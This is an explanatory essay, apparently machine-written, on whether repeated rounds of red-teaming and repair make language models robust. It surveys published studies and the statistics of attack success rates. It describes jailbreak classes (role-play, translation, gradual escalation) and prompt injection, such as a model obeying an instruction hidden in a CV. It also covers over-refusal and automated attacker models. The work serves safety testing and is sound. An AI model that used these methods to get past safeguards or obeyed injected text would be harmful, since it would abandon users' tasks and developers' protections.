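# Whether repeated red-teaming and fixing makes an AI model robust

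## What a round of attack and repair is, and what it would mean to converge

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it, with its owner's consent, to find failures before others do. The practice is older than AI. Armies and computer-security firms have long had one team play the enemy. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, adopted it because these models learn from vast amounts of text and can produce material their developers don't want, such as instructions for a weapon or a fraudulent email written in a bank's style. Developers train the models to refuse requests for such material, and red-teamers look for inputs on which that training fails.

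A developer who learns of such an input usually repairs the model and hands it back to the red team. Microsoft called this a "break-fix cycle" in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), which describes how it prepared its small Phi-3 models. One pass through the cycle (attack, record, fix, retest) is a round. Many rounds might produce a model that resists attack, one that only takes more effort to attack, or one that attackers leave alone because they have found another way to achieve the same goal.

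### Attacks and mitigations

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker, the person typing, might ask for the forbidden text as part of a role-play, translate the request into a language with few speakers, or build up to it gradually over a long, innocent-looking conversation. Attacks that exploit the same weakness form an attack class, such as role-play or gradual escalation. Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because anyone who obtains one can use it without skill.

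In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model obeys it. An injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can send messages, run code or spend money. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a safety and testing report) for its model Claude Opus 5 points out that one planted text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim.

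A mitigation is any change that a developer makes in response to a successful attack. Further training changes the model itself. A safeguard classifier, which is either a separate model or a detector on the main model's internal activity, blocks harmful inputs or outputs without changing the main model. Developers can also ban accounts, or remove the permissions that would let a hijacked agent do damage. Mitigations can differ considerably in how much they reduce an attack's success rate. Anthropic attacked its Chrome browser extension with a program that combines known injection techniques. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards around Opus 4.5 reduced this to 1.4%.

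Any of these changes can cause over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking legitimate requests. A model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks but useless, so an attack success rate means little without knowing which legitimate requests the model still answers.

### One weakness through one round

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant with a flaw nobody there knows about. The assistant refuses a direct request for a phishing email (a message that impersonates a trusted sender to steal passwords), but writes one if the user asks for it as a prop in a stage play. The figures that follow are invented.

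The company starts with a policy that defines what counts as a failure, because the red team needs to know what to look for. Under this policy, the model fails if it writes a phishing email that a criminal could send unedited. It may explain how to recognise a phishing email, or write a play in which a character merely talks about fraud. Five red-teamers then write 400 attempts to make the model fail and record its answers.

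The next step is labelling, in which a judge, human or automatic, marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. The choice of judge can outweigh every other factor in the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods against three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. Translating requests into languages with few speakers succeeded on 96.0% of them when the judge only checked that the answer contained no stock phrase of refusal, but on 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The stricter judge's accuracy was not independently checked either, so the gap does not reveal the true success rate. Still, a company that relied on the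 phrase-checker would use the round to repair failures that had not occurred.

In the invented case, the judge marks 60 of the 400 attempts as successes, most of them stage plays. The company trains the model to refuse these 60 and some reworded versions, and mixes in harmless requests about theatre so that the model does not learn to refuse drama. When the company retests the model, 2 of the 60 old attacks still work, so known-attack success, the rate at which attacks from earlier rounds work after the fix, is about 3%. The repair also increased over-refusal, and the model now refuses 7 of 200 ordinary requests, up from 2.

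Finally, the red-teamers make 400 new attempts, and 22 succeed. Fresh-attack success, the rate for newly written attacks against the fixed model, is 5.5%, down from 15%. Most of the 22 use gradual escalation, which the training had not covered. All 22 become material for the next round. The company also reruns the old 60 attacks each round, since later training can undo an earlier repair.

The drop from 15% to 5.5% shows progress only if it meets two conditions that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out for any comparison of success rates. The two numbers must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. The paper gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares survival after three years under one treatment with survival after two years under another. The company could easily make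 the same mistake in red-teaming. If it counted a request as broken in the first round when any of ten tries succeeded, but gave each request only one try in the second round, the rate would probably fall even with no repair.

### What repetition does to a small success rate

"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's system card gives both for a test of prompt injection against coding agents, in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

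A short formula connects the two under an idealised assumption. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the odds of another, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and therefore

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* = 0.001, the model withstands 999 attempts in 1,000, and an attacker has about a 9.5% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. A repair that cuts *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps if attempts are slow or the developer notices them, but it may not matter if the attacker can run a script overnight.

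Even a low success rate produces many successful attacks when there are enough attempts. In a public prompt-injection competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on a range of models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, and more than 8,000 attacks succeeded.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the attacker's success when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts succeed 1% of the time on one request in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate per attempt is again 0.001, but after 1,000 tries at each request the attacker has broken about 10% of them, not the 63% the formula gives, and more tries would not help. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case in *How Do Large Language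 Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over many requests, success climbs much more slowly if enough of them have a tiny *p*, because those requests remain unbroken long after the rest have been broken. They found this pattern in jailbreaking data for versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, but not for Llama 3 8B, a small open model that was broken on every request within the number of attempts allowed. The exact shape of the averaged curve is disputed (*Escaping Alignment* (2026) rejects the clean power law that earlier work had fitted), but the effect is visible without settling that.

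Repeated attacks can succeed much less often than they would if each attempt were independent and equally likely to work. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections against that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With independent attempts, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The gap was larger in Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all of them in a single scenario out of 14, although the attacker had 200 tries at each. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about nine scenarios.

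But an attacker's chance of success rises if he studies each refusal and adjusts. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or adjusted for the particular defence it faces. If he starts at *p* = 0.001 and doubles it after every 200 attempts, he has a 99.8% chance of success within 1,000 attempts, against 63% for an attacker who learns nothing. Detection lowers the chance again. A developer who bans the account after 50 suspicious attempts cuts *k* to 50, at least until the attacker opens another account.

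Repeating a harmful request unchanged can succeed where a single attempt fails. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the stricter judge counted a success on half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent, and picking the worst of 100 gives a judge 100 chances to err, so the true share may be lower, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a weakness has gone.

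### Five claims that go by one name

In mathematics, a sequence converges when it settles towards a limit, which need not be zero. If the success rate of fresh attacks runs 15%, 8%, 6%, 5.3%, 5.1% over successive rounds, it is converging, probably to about 5%. A claim that a developer's rounds converge is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is settling and at what value. It could refer to at least five quantities, and each can settle without the next one doing so.

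The most modest claim is that old attacks stay fixed. The company with the stage plays can make this claim after one round. But the model may have learned little more than what those 60 prompts look like, in which case the same five people could reword them and succeed as often as before. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

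It is harder to show that new attacks from the same team succeed less often. Memorising old prompts does not help the model here, because the wording is new, but the attackers still have the same habits. If five red-teamers rely on plays and slow escalation, a model trained on their attacks will eventually stop almost all their new attempts. A newcomer who writes in a language none of them speaks may still get through quickly.

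A developer can test for that by holding out a whole class of attacks, such as translation attacks, from the defence's training and using it only to measure the defence. If held-out attacks succeed less often after each round, the model has apparently learned something about harmful requests and not only about the disguises seen in training. An attack can still be cheap, however. Suppose the success rate of held-out attacks falls from 20% to 1%. If attempts are independent and cost a cent each, 300 of them cost three dollars and have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Held-out attacks are also usually fixed texts, and according to Anthropic's system card, a model can do well against a fixed set and remain vulnerable to novel approaches.

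Another claim is that even the easiest successful attack takes more resources than attackers will spend. One easy method that works makes this false, no matter how many others fail. The claim also depends on who is attacking, since the resources required might deter a petty fraudster but not an intelligence service. And it can become false without any change to the model. If an expert spends six months developing a universal jailbreak and then posts it online, others can use it without repeating the work.

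The strongest claim is that no successful attack exists. It covers every possible input, but red-teamers can only test a sample. Willison (2026) described an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection, and observed that this gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about once in 2,000 tries, but the failures establish nothing about other kinds of attempt.

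The same caution applies to a better-known result. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood ten prompt injection attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this result alongside an earlier admission by OpenAI that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because the result is good evidence of progress against attackers like the ones in the test, but no test of that form could establish the strongest claim.

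### The aim as Microsoft's red team states it

In January 2025, after attacking more than 100 of the company's generative AI products, Microsoft's AI red team wrote that it aims to raise the cost of a successful attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain. The team takes this aim from ordinary computer security and does not expect guarantees. One way it recommends to raise the cost is through break-fix cycles, in which developers repeat red-teaming and mitigation until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Because a mitigation can introduce new risks, the team prefers continued attack and defence to a single exercise. Its last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

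The team hopes that prompt injection will follow the path of the buffer overflow, a programming flaw that let attackers insert commands into a computer's memory. Engineers have largely brought that flaw under control, though they haven't eliminated it. David C doubts the comparison with older flaws. Conventional software handles data and instructions differently, and engineers could enforce that separation to counter SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form on a web page. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the same way. He therefore advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the model can do when one does. If a system cannot tolerate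 the remaining risk, he suggests, it may be a poor use for a language model.

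## What human red-team rounds have shown

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers at Facebook (now Meta), Anthropic and Microsoft published results from exercises in which people attacked a language system and its developers used the attacks to repair it. All of these systems are now obsolete, so the attackers' success rates are weak evidence of how hard a current model is to attack. The results are still a useful record of how human attackers fare from one round to the next, and of how difficult that is to measure.

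### Early rounds on narrow tasks

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, wanted a filter that could detect offensive messages even when people tried to evade it. They first trained the filter on about 115,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Then they asked crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but the filter marked as safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with someone the writer had just met online.

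A worker could earn up to five points in a session and had two tries at each point. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the filter on most of them and opened the next round. Over three rounds the average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. The success rate for single messages fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then to 18.3%. This rate is easier to interpret than the score because it doesn't depend on the second try.

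From the second round on, however, a message had to get past both the newest filter and the original one. This rule could have lowered the scores even if the repairs had done nothing, but it had little effect, because fewer than 1% of messages beat the newest filter but failed against the original. The share of the workers' messages that got past the original filter, which nobody had repaired, was 74.3% in the first round, 75.8% in the second and 83.2% in the third. This suggests that the workers were not getting worse at writing deceptive insults, though the check is rough because they were writing with the newest filter in mind.

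Workers trying to beat the filter changed their messages as the obvious ones stopped working. When the researchers asked other workers to write something offensive with no filter to beat, 18.2% of the messages contained a word from a list of obscenities. The share was 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Workers in the adversarial rounds turned to negation, figures of speech and insults that only make sense with some knowledge of the world.

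The researchers also used these ordinary offensive messages to test whether training on attacks helped more than training on the same amount of other data. They trained one filter on 2,400 of the attacks and another on 2,400 ordinary messages, then tested both on attacks left out of training. They scored the filters by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a filter catches most offensive messages and rarely flags harmless ones. The filter trained on attacks scored 67.6 and the other 41.8. But the repairs made the filter more likely to flag messages in general. On the Wikipedia comments, about 15% of what the original filter flagged was harmless, and this share rose to about 29% after three rounds.

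For a fourth round, the researchers showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply. The filter judged each message by itself, so it could not detect a reply that was harmful only in context, such as encouragement given to someone who has just asked whether to hurt themselves. The average score went back up to 2.89. The success rate for single messages was 76.8%, which should have produced an average score of about 4.7, so the two figures are inconsistent, although both rose. Three rounds of repair had made one class of attack much less successful but did not prevent a closely related one. More examples alone did not fix this. On the new attacks, a retrained filter scored 59.0 when it read only the last message and 66.4 when it also read the conversation before it.

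Three rounds are too few to distinguish a success rate that is levelling off from one that is still falling. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports on 20 rounds. The model read a paragraph and a sentence, and had to decide whether the sentence followed from the paragraph. An attack succeeded if the model got the sentence wrong and people agreed on the right answer. The task did not involve harmful content, so the results are less relevant to jailbreaks, but they are easier to trust because there is much less room for dispute over what counts as a success.

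The researchers used only ten paragraphs so that the task was small enough to repeat. In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences about them and earned a bonus for every sentence that fooled the model. Other workers, who did not see the intended answer, checked the sentences. The researchers then retrained the model on everything collected so far. Each round took about 24 hours.

The researchers ran the same procedure with two other groups of workers. One group attacked a model that was never updated, and the other wrote sentences with no model to fool. Over the 20 rounds, workers fooled the updated model less and less often, while the rate for the unchanged model stayed roughly level. All the groups worked in parallel, at the same time of day, so boredom or a change in the workforce would probably have affected both rates. This is good evidence that repeated repair can make fresh attacks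 less successful, at least when the attackers come from the same pool and work on the same material.

The researchers stopped after 20 rounds because the model's accuracy was beginning to level off. They tested it on about 1,000 sentences that specialists had written without trying to fool any model, and it answered 84.4% correctly, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on sentences from the group that had no model to fool. After the first four rounds, however, that group's sentences had been the better training data, so a developer who stopped then would have concluded that the adversarial work was wasted.

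The gains did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. The model from round 20 did about as well as the starting model on two test sets drawn from other texts. If red-teaming works the same way, it could make a model much harder to break, but only on the topics its testers cover.

### Violations per person per hour

Meta ran human red-team rounds on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), more than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They worked in small teams, each focused on one type of harm or attack. After each exercise, Meta analysed the conversations and used data from them to train the next version. It repeated this over several months as it released new versions internally.

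Meta measured progress by the average number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating response, meaning one that broke its safety guidelines. If *N* testers work *T* hours each and find *V* such prompts between them, the measure is

γ = *V* / (*N* × *T*).

Meta called γ the model's robustness, although a lower value is better. γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

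At 1.8 violations per hour, a tester found one about every 33 minutes, compared with about every 2.2 hours at 0.45 per hour. The labour needed for one success rose fourfold but was still low. Someone as good as Meta's testers could expect to succeed once or twice in an afternoon of attacking the repaired model. A hundred such people would find 45 violations an hour, or 360 in an eight-hour day.

The measure γ equals *r* × *p*, where *r* is the number of attempts a tester makes per hour and *p* is the share that succeed, and the two can change separately. Ten attempts an hour with an 18% success rate give a γ of 1.8. If the tester switches to long conversations and only has time for five attempts, γ falls to 0.9 although *p* is the same. Meta's testers also had to label each conversation after finishing it, which took more time. A count per hour is still useful for estimating the effort an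 attack takes, because that includes the attacker's time, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model refusing a larger share of attempts.

Two values are also not enough to show whether the rate was still falling. Meta did not give the number of rounds or the values in between, so γ could have halved in each of two rounds and still been falling, or it could have dropped quickly to 0.5 and then barely moved. Meta expected further red-teaming to bring more improvement, and it may have been right.

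Meta tracked how well each new version withstood the prompts that had broken the previous one. On average, the new version rejected 90% of them. The other 10% still worked unchanged, even though Meta had trained the new version on data from the same exercises.

The testers' comments show the effect of some of the repairs. Early versions produced unsafe text without flagging it. Slightly later ones called the content inappropriate but still produced it, and the latest versions no longer did this. Testers also found that early versions refused some direct requests but reliably complied when asked for the same content as a song, story or poem.

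In a separate experiment, Meta varied the amount of safety data used in training and found that with more of it, the model refused more legitimate requests. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It refused much more often on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

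*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes recurring red-team exercises on Meta's next generation of models, a year after Llama 2. Testers still got policy-violating answers by presenting requests as hypothetical or fictional, and by writing in languages for which there was little safety training. Testers had already tried hypothetical questions on Llama 2. Llama 3 was a new model, so this does not mean that an earlier fix had failed, but a year of experience with this type of attack had not been enough to prevent it.

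Other attacks involved the model's use of tools, the outside programs it can call to do part of a task. When testers asked early versions to use several tools at once, one of them for a harmful purpose, the model sometimes used them all. Red-teaming a text-only model could not have exposed this weakness. When developers add a new ability between rounds, they also add new ways to attack the model, so attacks can succeed more often even if every earlier fix still works.

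### Comparing models is different from repairing one

The most detailed early account of human red-teaming is Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which covers 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The workers tried to make an assistant say something harmful in short conversations, and rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. The researchers also scored the assistant's replies with a second model, which they had trained on human judgements of which answers were more harmful.

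The assistant came in three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and four types. The first was a plain language model. The second had a prompt with sample conversations that showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling, generating 16 answers and showing the worker the two that the scoring model ranked least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people, or a model of their preferences, judge to be better. The researchers assigned workers to assistants at random and did not tell them which one they were attacking, so differences between the assistants are unlikely to come from differences between the workers.

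By the automatic harm score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack, but often because they gave evasive answers. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised the researchers because the same prompt had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests, which used fixed texts. They suggested that fixed texts may be an easier test than a conversation with a person trying to cause trouble. If so, a developer who retests a fix only on old prompts could think it works when it makes no difference against a live attacker.

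The study does not measure how robustness changes over repeated rounds of attack and repair. The 52-billion-parameter model is not a repaired version of the 2.7-billion-parameter one, so the trend with size cannot show what a second or third repair would do. The study does include something close to a single round. The researchers built the scoring model from attacks on the prompted model, then used it to build the rejection sampling and RLHF assistants, which workers also attacked. These assistants gave less harmful answers on average, though many harmful ones remained. The researchers did not then repair these assistants and have workers attack them again.

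The trend with size appears in the automatic score but not in the workers' own ratings of success. The RLHF models also had an advantage on the automatic score because the researchers had trained them to do well on it.

Three reviewers who re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks often disagreed with the original workers and with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.32 for the five-point rating and 0.49 when attacks were classed only as successes or failures. A modest difference in ratings between two rounds could therefore come from a change of raters.

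Collecting many attacks also did not ensure variety. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the data, and nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned to program. The most telling gap in the workers' nearly 39,000 attacks was the absence of role-play, a simple class of attack. Anthropic's own staff found in informal tests that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they told it to play a malevolent character.

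In a related Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) retrained their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. They gave each new version to crowdworkers, who asked it for help and did not attack it. The study's data consist of comparisons, in which a worker chooses between two answers. About 42,000 red-teaming comparisons came from the first model and 2,000 from the models with rejection sampling. The weekly versions yielded 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and none for red-teaming. The regular retraining began after the red-teaming had ended, so neither Anthropic study shows how well new attacks worked against one model as it was repeatedly fixed.

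### A before-and-after test at Microsoft

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes how Microsoft put one family of models through repeated rounds of attack and repair. In each round, the developers assembled safety data, trained the model on it, and ran standard tests to pick the most promising version. A red team independent of the developers then attacked that version, and its findings determined what the next set of safety data should cover.

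The red team imitated ordinary users who simply ask for harmful material and moderately skilled attackers who use well-known jailbreaks, simple ways of encoding a request, or gradual escalation. The team automated much of this work, using the language model GPT-4 as the attacker in some of the longer conversations, and checked the automatic scores by hand. Testers also carried out the gradual escalation by hand.

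After several rounds of red-teaming and fixing, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content on a set of prompts that Microsoft's red team had used. Microsoft did not state how many rounds there were, or whether it had kept these prompts out of the training data. Some of that data was written to address risks that the red team had reported. The 75% is therefore best understood as a fall in the success rate of known attacks. The red team made new attacks in every round, but Microsoft did not publish their success rate, so readers cannot tell whether new attacks became less successful.

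A different test suggests a smaller improvement. Microsoft used an automated system to hold adversarial conversations with several models, and in the jailbreak scenario it measured the share of responses that were harmful to any degree. That share was 15.0% for Phi-2, an older model that almost never refused harmful requests, and between 10.7% and 12.3% for the finished Phi-3 models. The two results do not contradict each other, because Phi-2 is not the same as Phi-3 before its safety training and this measure includes very mild harm. They show how much the size of an improvement can depend on the prompts and the threshold for harm.

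The finished models also refused many harmless requests. Microsoft tested them on XSTest, a public set of 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Some of the Phi-3 models' apparent robustness may therefore be a general reluctance to answer.

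The clearest result from new attacks comes from a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, which fluent speakers attacked by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. In all four languages, it usually refused direct requests and withstood well-known jailbreaks, which have fixed wording. But when the testers used role-play over several turns and adjusted to the model's answers, they obtained sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language.

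### How these curves can mislead

The success rate of attacks depends partly on how robust the model is, but also on who is attacking, what they have to do, how they are paid and which prompts the developer counts. Because all of these other factors can change between rounds, a falling success rate does not prove that the model is getting more robust.

Testers may get tired. People who have spent weeks on the same few categories of harm may try fewer ideas or give up sooner, so they find less even if the model has not changed. This makes the curve fall too steeply and exaggerates progress. The remedy is the one that Wallace and colleagues used, which is to have similar people attack an unchanged model at the same time. Suppose testers find 2 violations an hour in the first round and 0.5 in the last, a fall to a quarter. If the rate against the unchanged model falls from 2 to 1 over the same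 period, the testers have become half as productive, and the repairs only account for the other half of the reduction:

(0.5 / 2) ÷ (1 / 2) = 0.5.

Meta described no such control for Llama 2, so an unknown part of the fall from 1.8 to 0.45 could be due to its testers.

Testers can also get better with practice, which has the opposite effect. If they improve as much as the model does, their success rate may stay flat. Bai and colleagues changed their pool of crowdworkers during the project and thought the quality of the work had probably gone up. They also discouraged repetition, and suspected that experienced workers had turned to more unusual conversations as a result. In a red-team exercise, these changes would make later rounds a harder test for the model and hide some of its progress. Testing an unchanged model alongside would correct for this too, since the success rate against it would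 rise.

Changes to the task can move the curve in either direction. Dinan and colleagues made later rounds harder by requiring messages to beat two filters instead of one, which risked exaggerating progress, although the effect turned out to be small. When they let workers use the context of a conversation, the task became easier and the scores went up. The definition of a violation can also change, as when Meta revised its guidelines for safe answers during development to include newly identified risks. If a team starts counting previously accepted answers as violations, its success rate rises and the model appears to have got worse.

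Payment influences which attacks people make. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some of these workers saved time by reusing one sentence and changing a word or two for each attack. If such a template works in the first round, it produces many successes. Once the developer trains the model to refuse it, the success rate drops sharply, which exaggerates progress because every harder attack still works. If the template never worked, the many failed copies make the model look robust from the start.

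Wallace and colleagues paid a bonus for each success, which discourages people from submitting attempts they expect to fail. It still gives them a reason to repeat the easiest attack for as long as it works, so the first round can again look worse than later ones. One way to avoid this is to pay only for rare and valuable finds, as Anthropic has done with bounties for universal jailbreaks of its safeguard classifiers.

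The most predictable distortion comes from testing a model on prompts it was trained on, which makes the repair look better than it is. This may partly explain the 90% rejection rate in *Llama 2* and the 75% reduction for Phi-3. A developer can avoid it by setting aside part of each round's attacks before training, as Dinan and colleagues did. On the attacks they set aside, their final filter had an F1 score of 78.2 for the first round, 62.1 for the second and 59.9 for the third. Without these attacks, they could not have seen that the filter had learned less from the later, subtler attacks than from the early ones.

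Holding out some prompts for testing does not help if the same few people wrote both the training and test prompts. A model that has adapted to their habits may still fail against new testers, so the results overstate progress. A developer could measure this effect by bringing in new testers for the last round and comparing their success rate with the old team's.

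## Training an attacking model and a defending model against each other

Developers can avoid some of the limits of human red-teamers, such as fatigue and repetition, by training a language model to write the attacks. They train this attacker against the model they want to repair, called the defender, either at the same time or in turn. They can retrain the attacker whenever the defender changes and continue until the attacker rarely succeeds, but it is less clear what this shows about the defender.

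### The loop step by step

Both models usually learn by reinforcement learning, with a program assigning the rewards. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model this way, mostly on prompt injection. The program first picks an ordinary task for the defender, a place in that task where an outsider could plant text, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside server. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft. It submits one final attack when it stops revising or runs out of time.

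Next, the program checks that the attack is valid, meaning that it changes only parts of the task that a real attacker could reach. An invalid attack earns no reward, because an attacker that could edit anything would find ways to win that no outsider could use. If the attack is valid, the program plants it and the defender continues working. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't earn it by doing nothing. The program then updates both models and picks another task.

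Jailbreaks need a different check, because the easiest way for the attacker to get an answer is to turn the harmful request into a harmless one. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, prevent this by multiplying two scores that each run from 0 to 1:

reward = bypass × intent.

The attacker's reward is the bypass score multiplied by the intent score. The bypass score is 0 if the defender refuses, and otherwise it is the average of how specific and how convincing the answer is. The intent score measures how far the answer does what the original request asked. For example, an answer that scores 0.8 for specificity and 0.6 for convincingness has a bypass score of 0.7. If it fully serves the original request, the intent score is 1 and the reward is 0.7. If the attacker has drifted to a harmless topic and the intent score is 0.1, the reward is 0.07. If the scores were added,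 the rewards would be 1.7 and 0.8, so an attacker that drifted would still earn nearly half as much reward as one that didn't.

A language model assigns the intent score, so the attacker could also learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Three of the researchers rated 100 answers by hand, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

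OpenAI's program updates both models continuously. The CHASE procedure trains them in turns, which is closer to the break-fix cycle of a human red team. The researchers train the attacker, collect its successful attacks, retrain the defender to refuse them, and train the attacker again against the retrained defender.

### Why the loop can go round in circles

Suppose a developer can train a model to resist role-play, translation or gradual escalation, but each kind of training leaves it weak against other attacks. The table gives invented attack success rates per attempt.

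| Attack | Defence against role-play | Defence against translation | Defence against escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Translation | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| Gradual escalation | 30% | 60% | 5% |

The attacker begins with role-play, and the developer trains the model against it, which cuts the success rate to 5%. After more training, the attacker switches to translation and succeeds 60% of the time. The developer fixes that, and the attacker switches to escalation. After the developer fixes that too, role-play works 60% of the time again, so the attacker returns to it and the developer returns to the first defence. Each side always makes its best reply to the other's last move, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

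A developer who measures the attack success rate just after each repair will get 5% every time and could easily conclude that the rate has settled there, even though it rises to 60% after each of the attacker's turns.

The loop repeats because each repair undoes an earlier one, as later training can do in real models. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing attacks from earlier rounds into the new training data. Suppose there is also a general defence that limits all three attacks to a 12% success rate. A developer who looks only at role-play will prefer the specialised defence, which lets through 5%. But once the training data contain both role-play and translation, the best specialised defence lets through 17.5% on average and the general one 12%, so the developer chooses the general defence in the second round. The attacker then can't get above 12% with any of the three attacks,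 and the loop stops repeating.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used replay in some later rounds. For one model, 1,680 of the 8,400 training examples in the third round came from earlier safety training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined replay with self-play, in which a single model is both attacker and defender.

Attackers can become too narrow as well. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that the attacker often settled on one style of attack. An attacker trained only against the role-play defence gains nothing by learning any attack except translation. Against an equal mix of the three defences in the table, any single attack succeeds about 32% of the time, but an attacker that first identifies the defence can succeed 60% of the time. Training against a population of defenders therefore rewards the attacker for probing.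 OpenAI's researchers trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for one model on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, as one would expect if the attacker had tailored them to each model.

A developer can check for circling by testing later attackers against earlier defenders. An attacker that only rotates through a few tricks will often do worse against an old defender than its predecessors did. Wallace and colleagues ran this check on a task in which the attacker tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Later attackers beat nearly every version of the defender more often than earlier attackers did, so they seem to have kept gaining skill. When the researchers trained only the attacker and left the defender unchanged, the attacker got better at beating that defender and worse at beating others.

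### Smaller gains in each iteration

Ge, Zhou and colleagues ran an early version of the loop in *MART* (2023). One model wrote prompts meant to draw unsafe answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a second model on safe answers to those prompts. After four rounds, the second model's rate of unsafe answers had fallen by 84.7% in the best case, though the models used are now obsolete.

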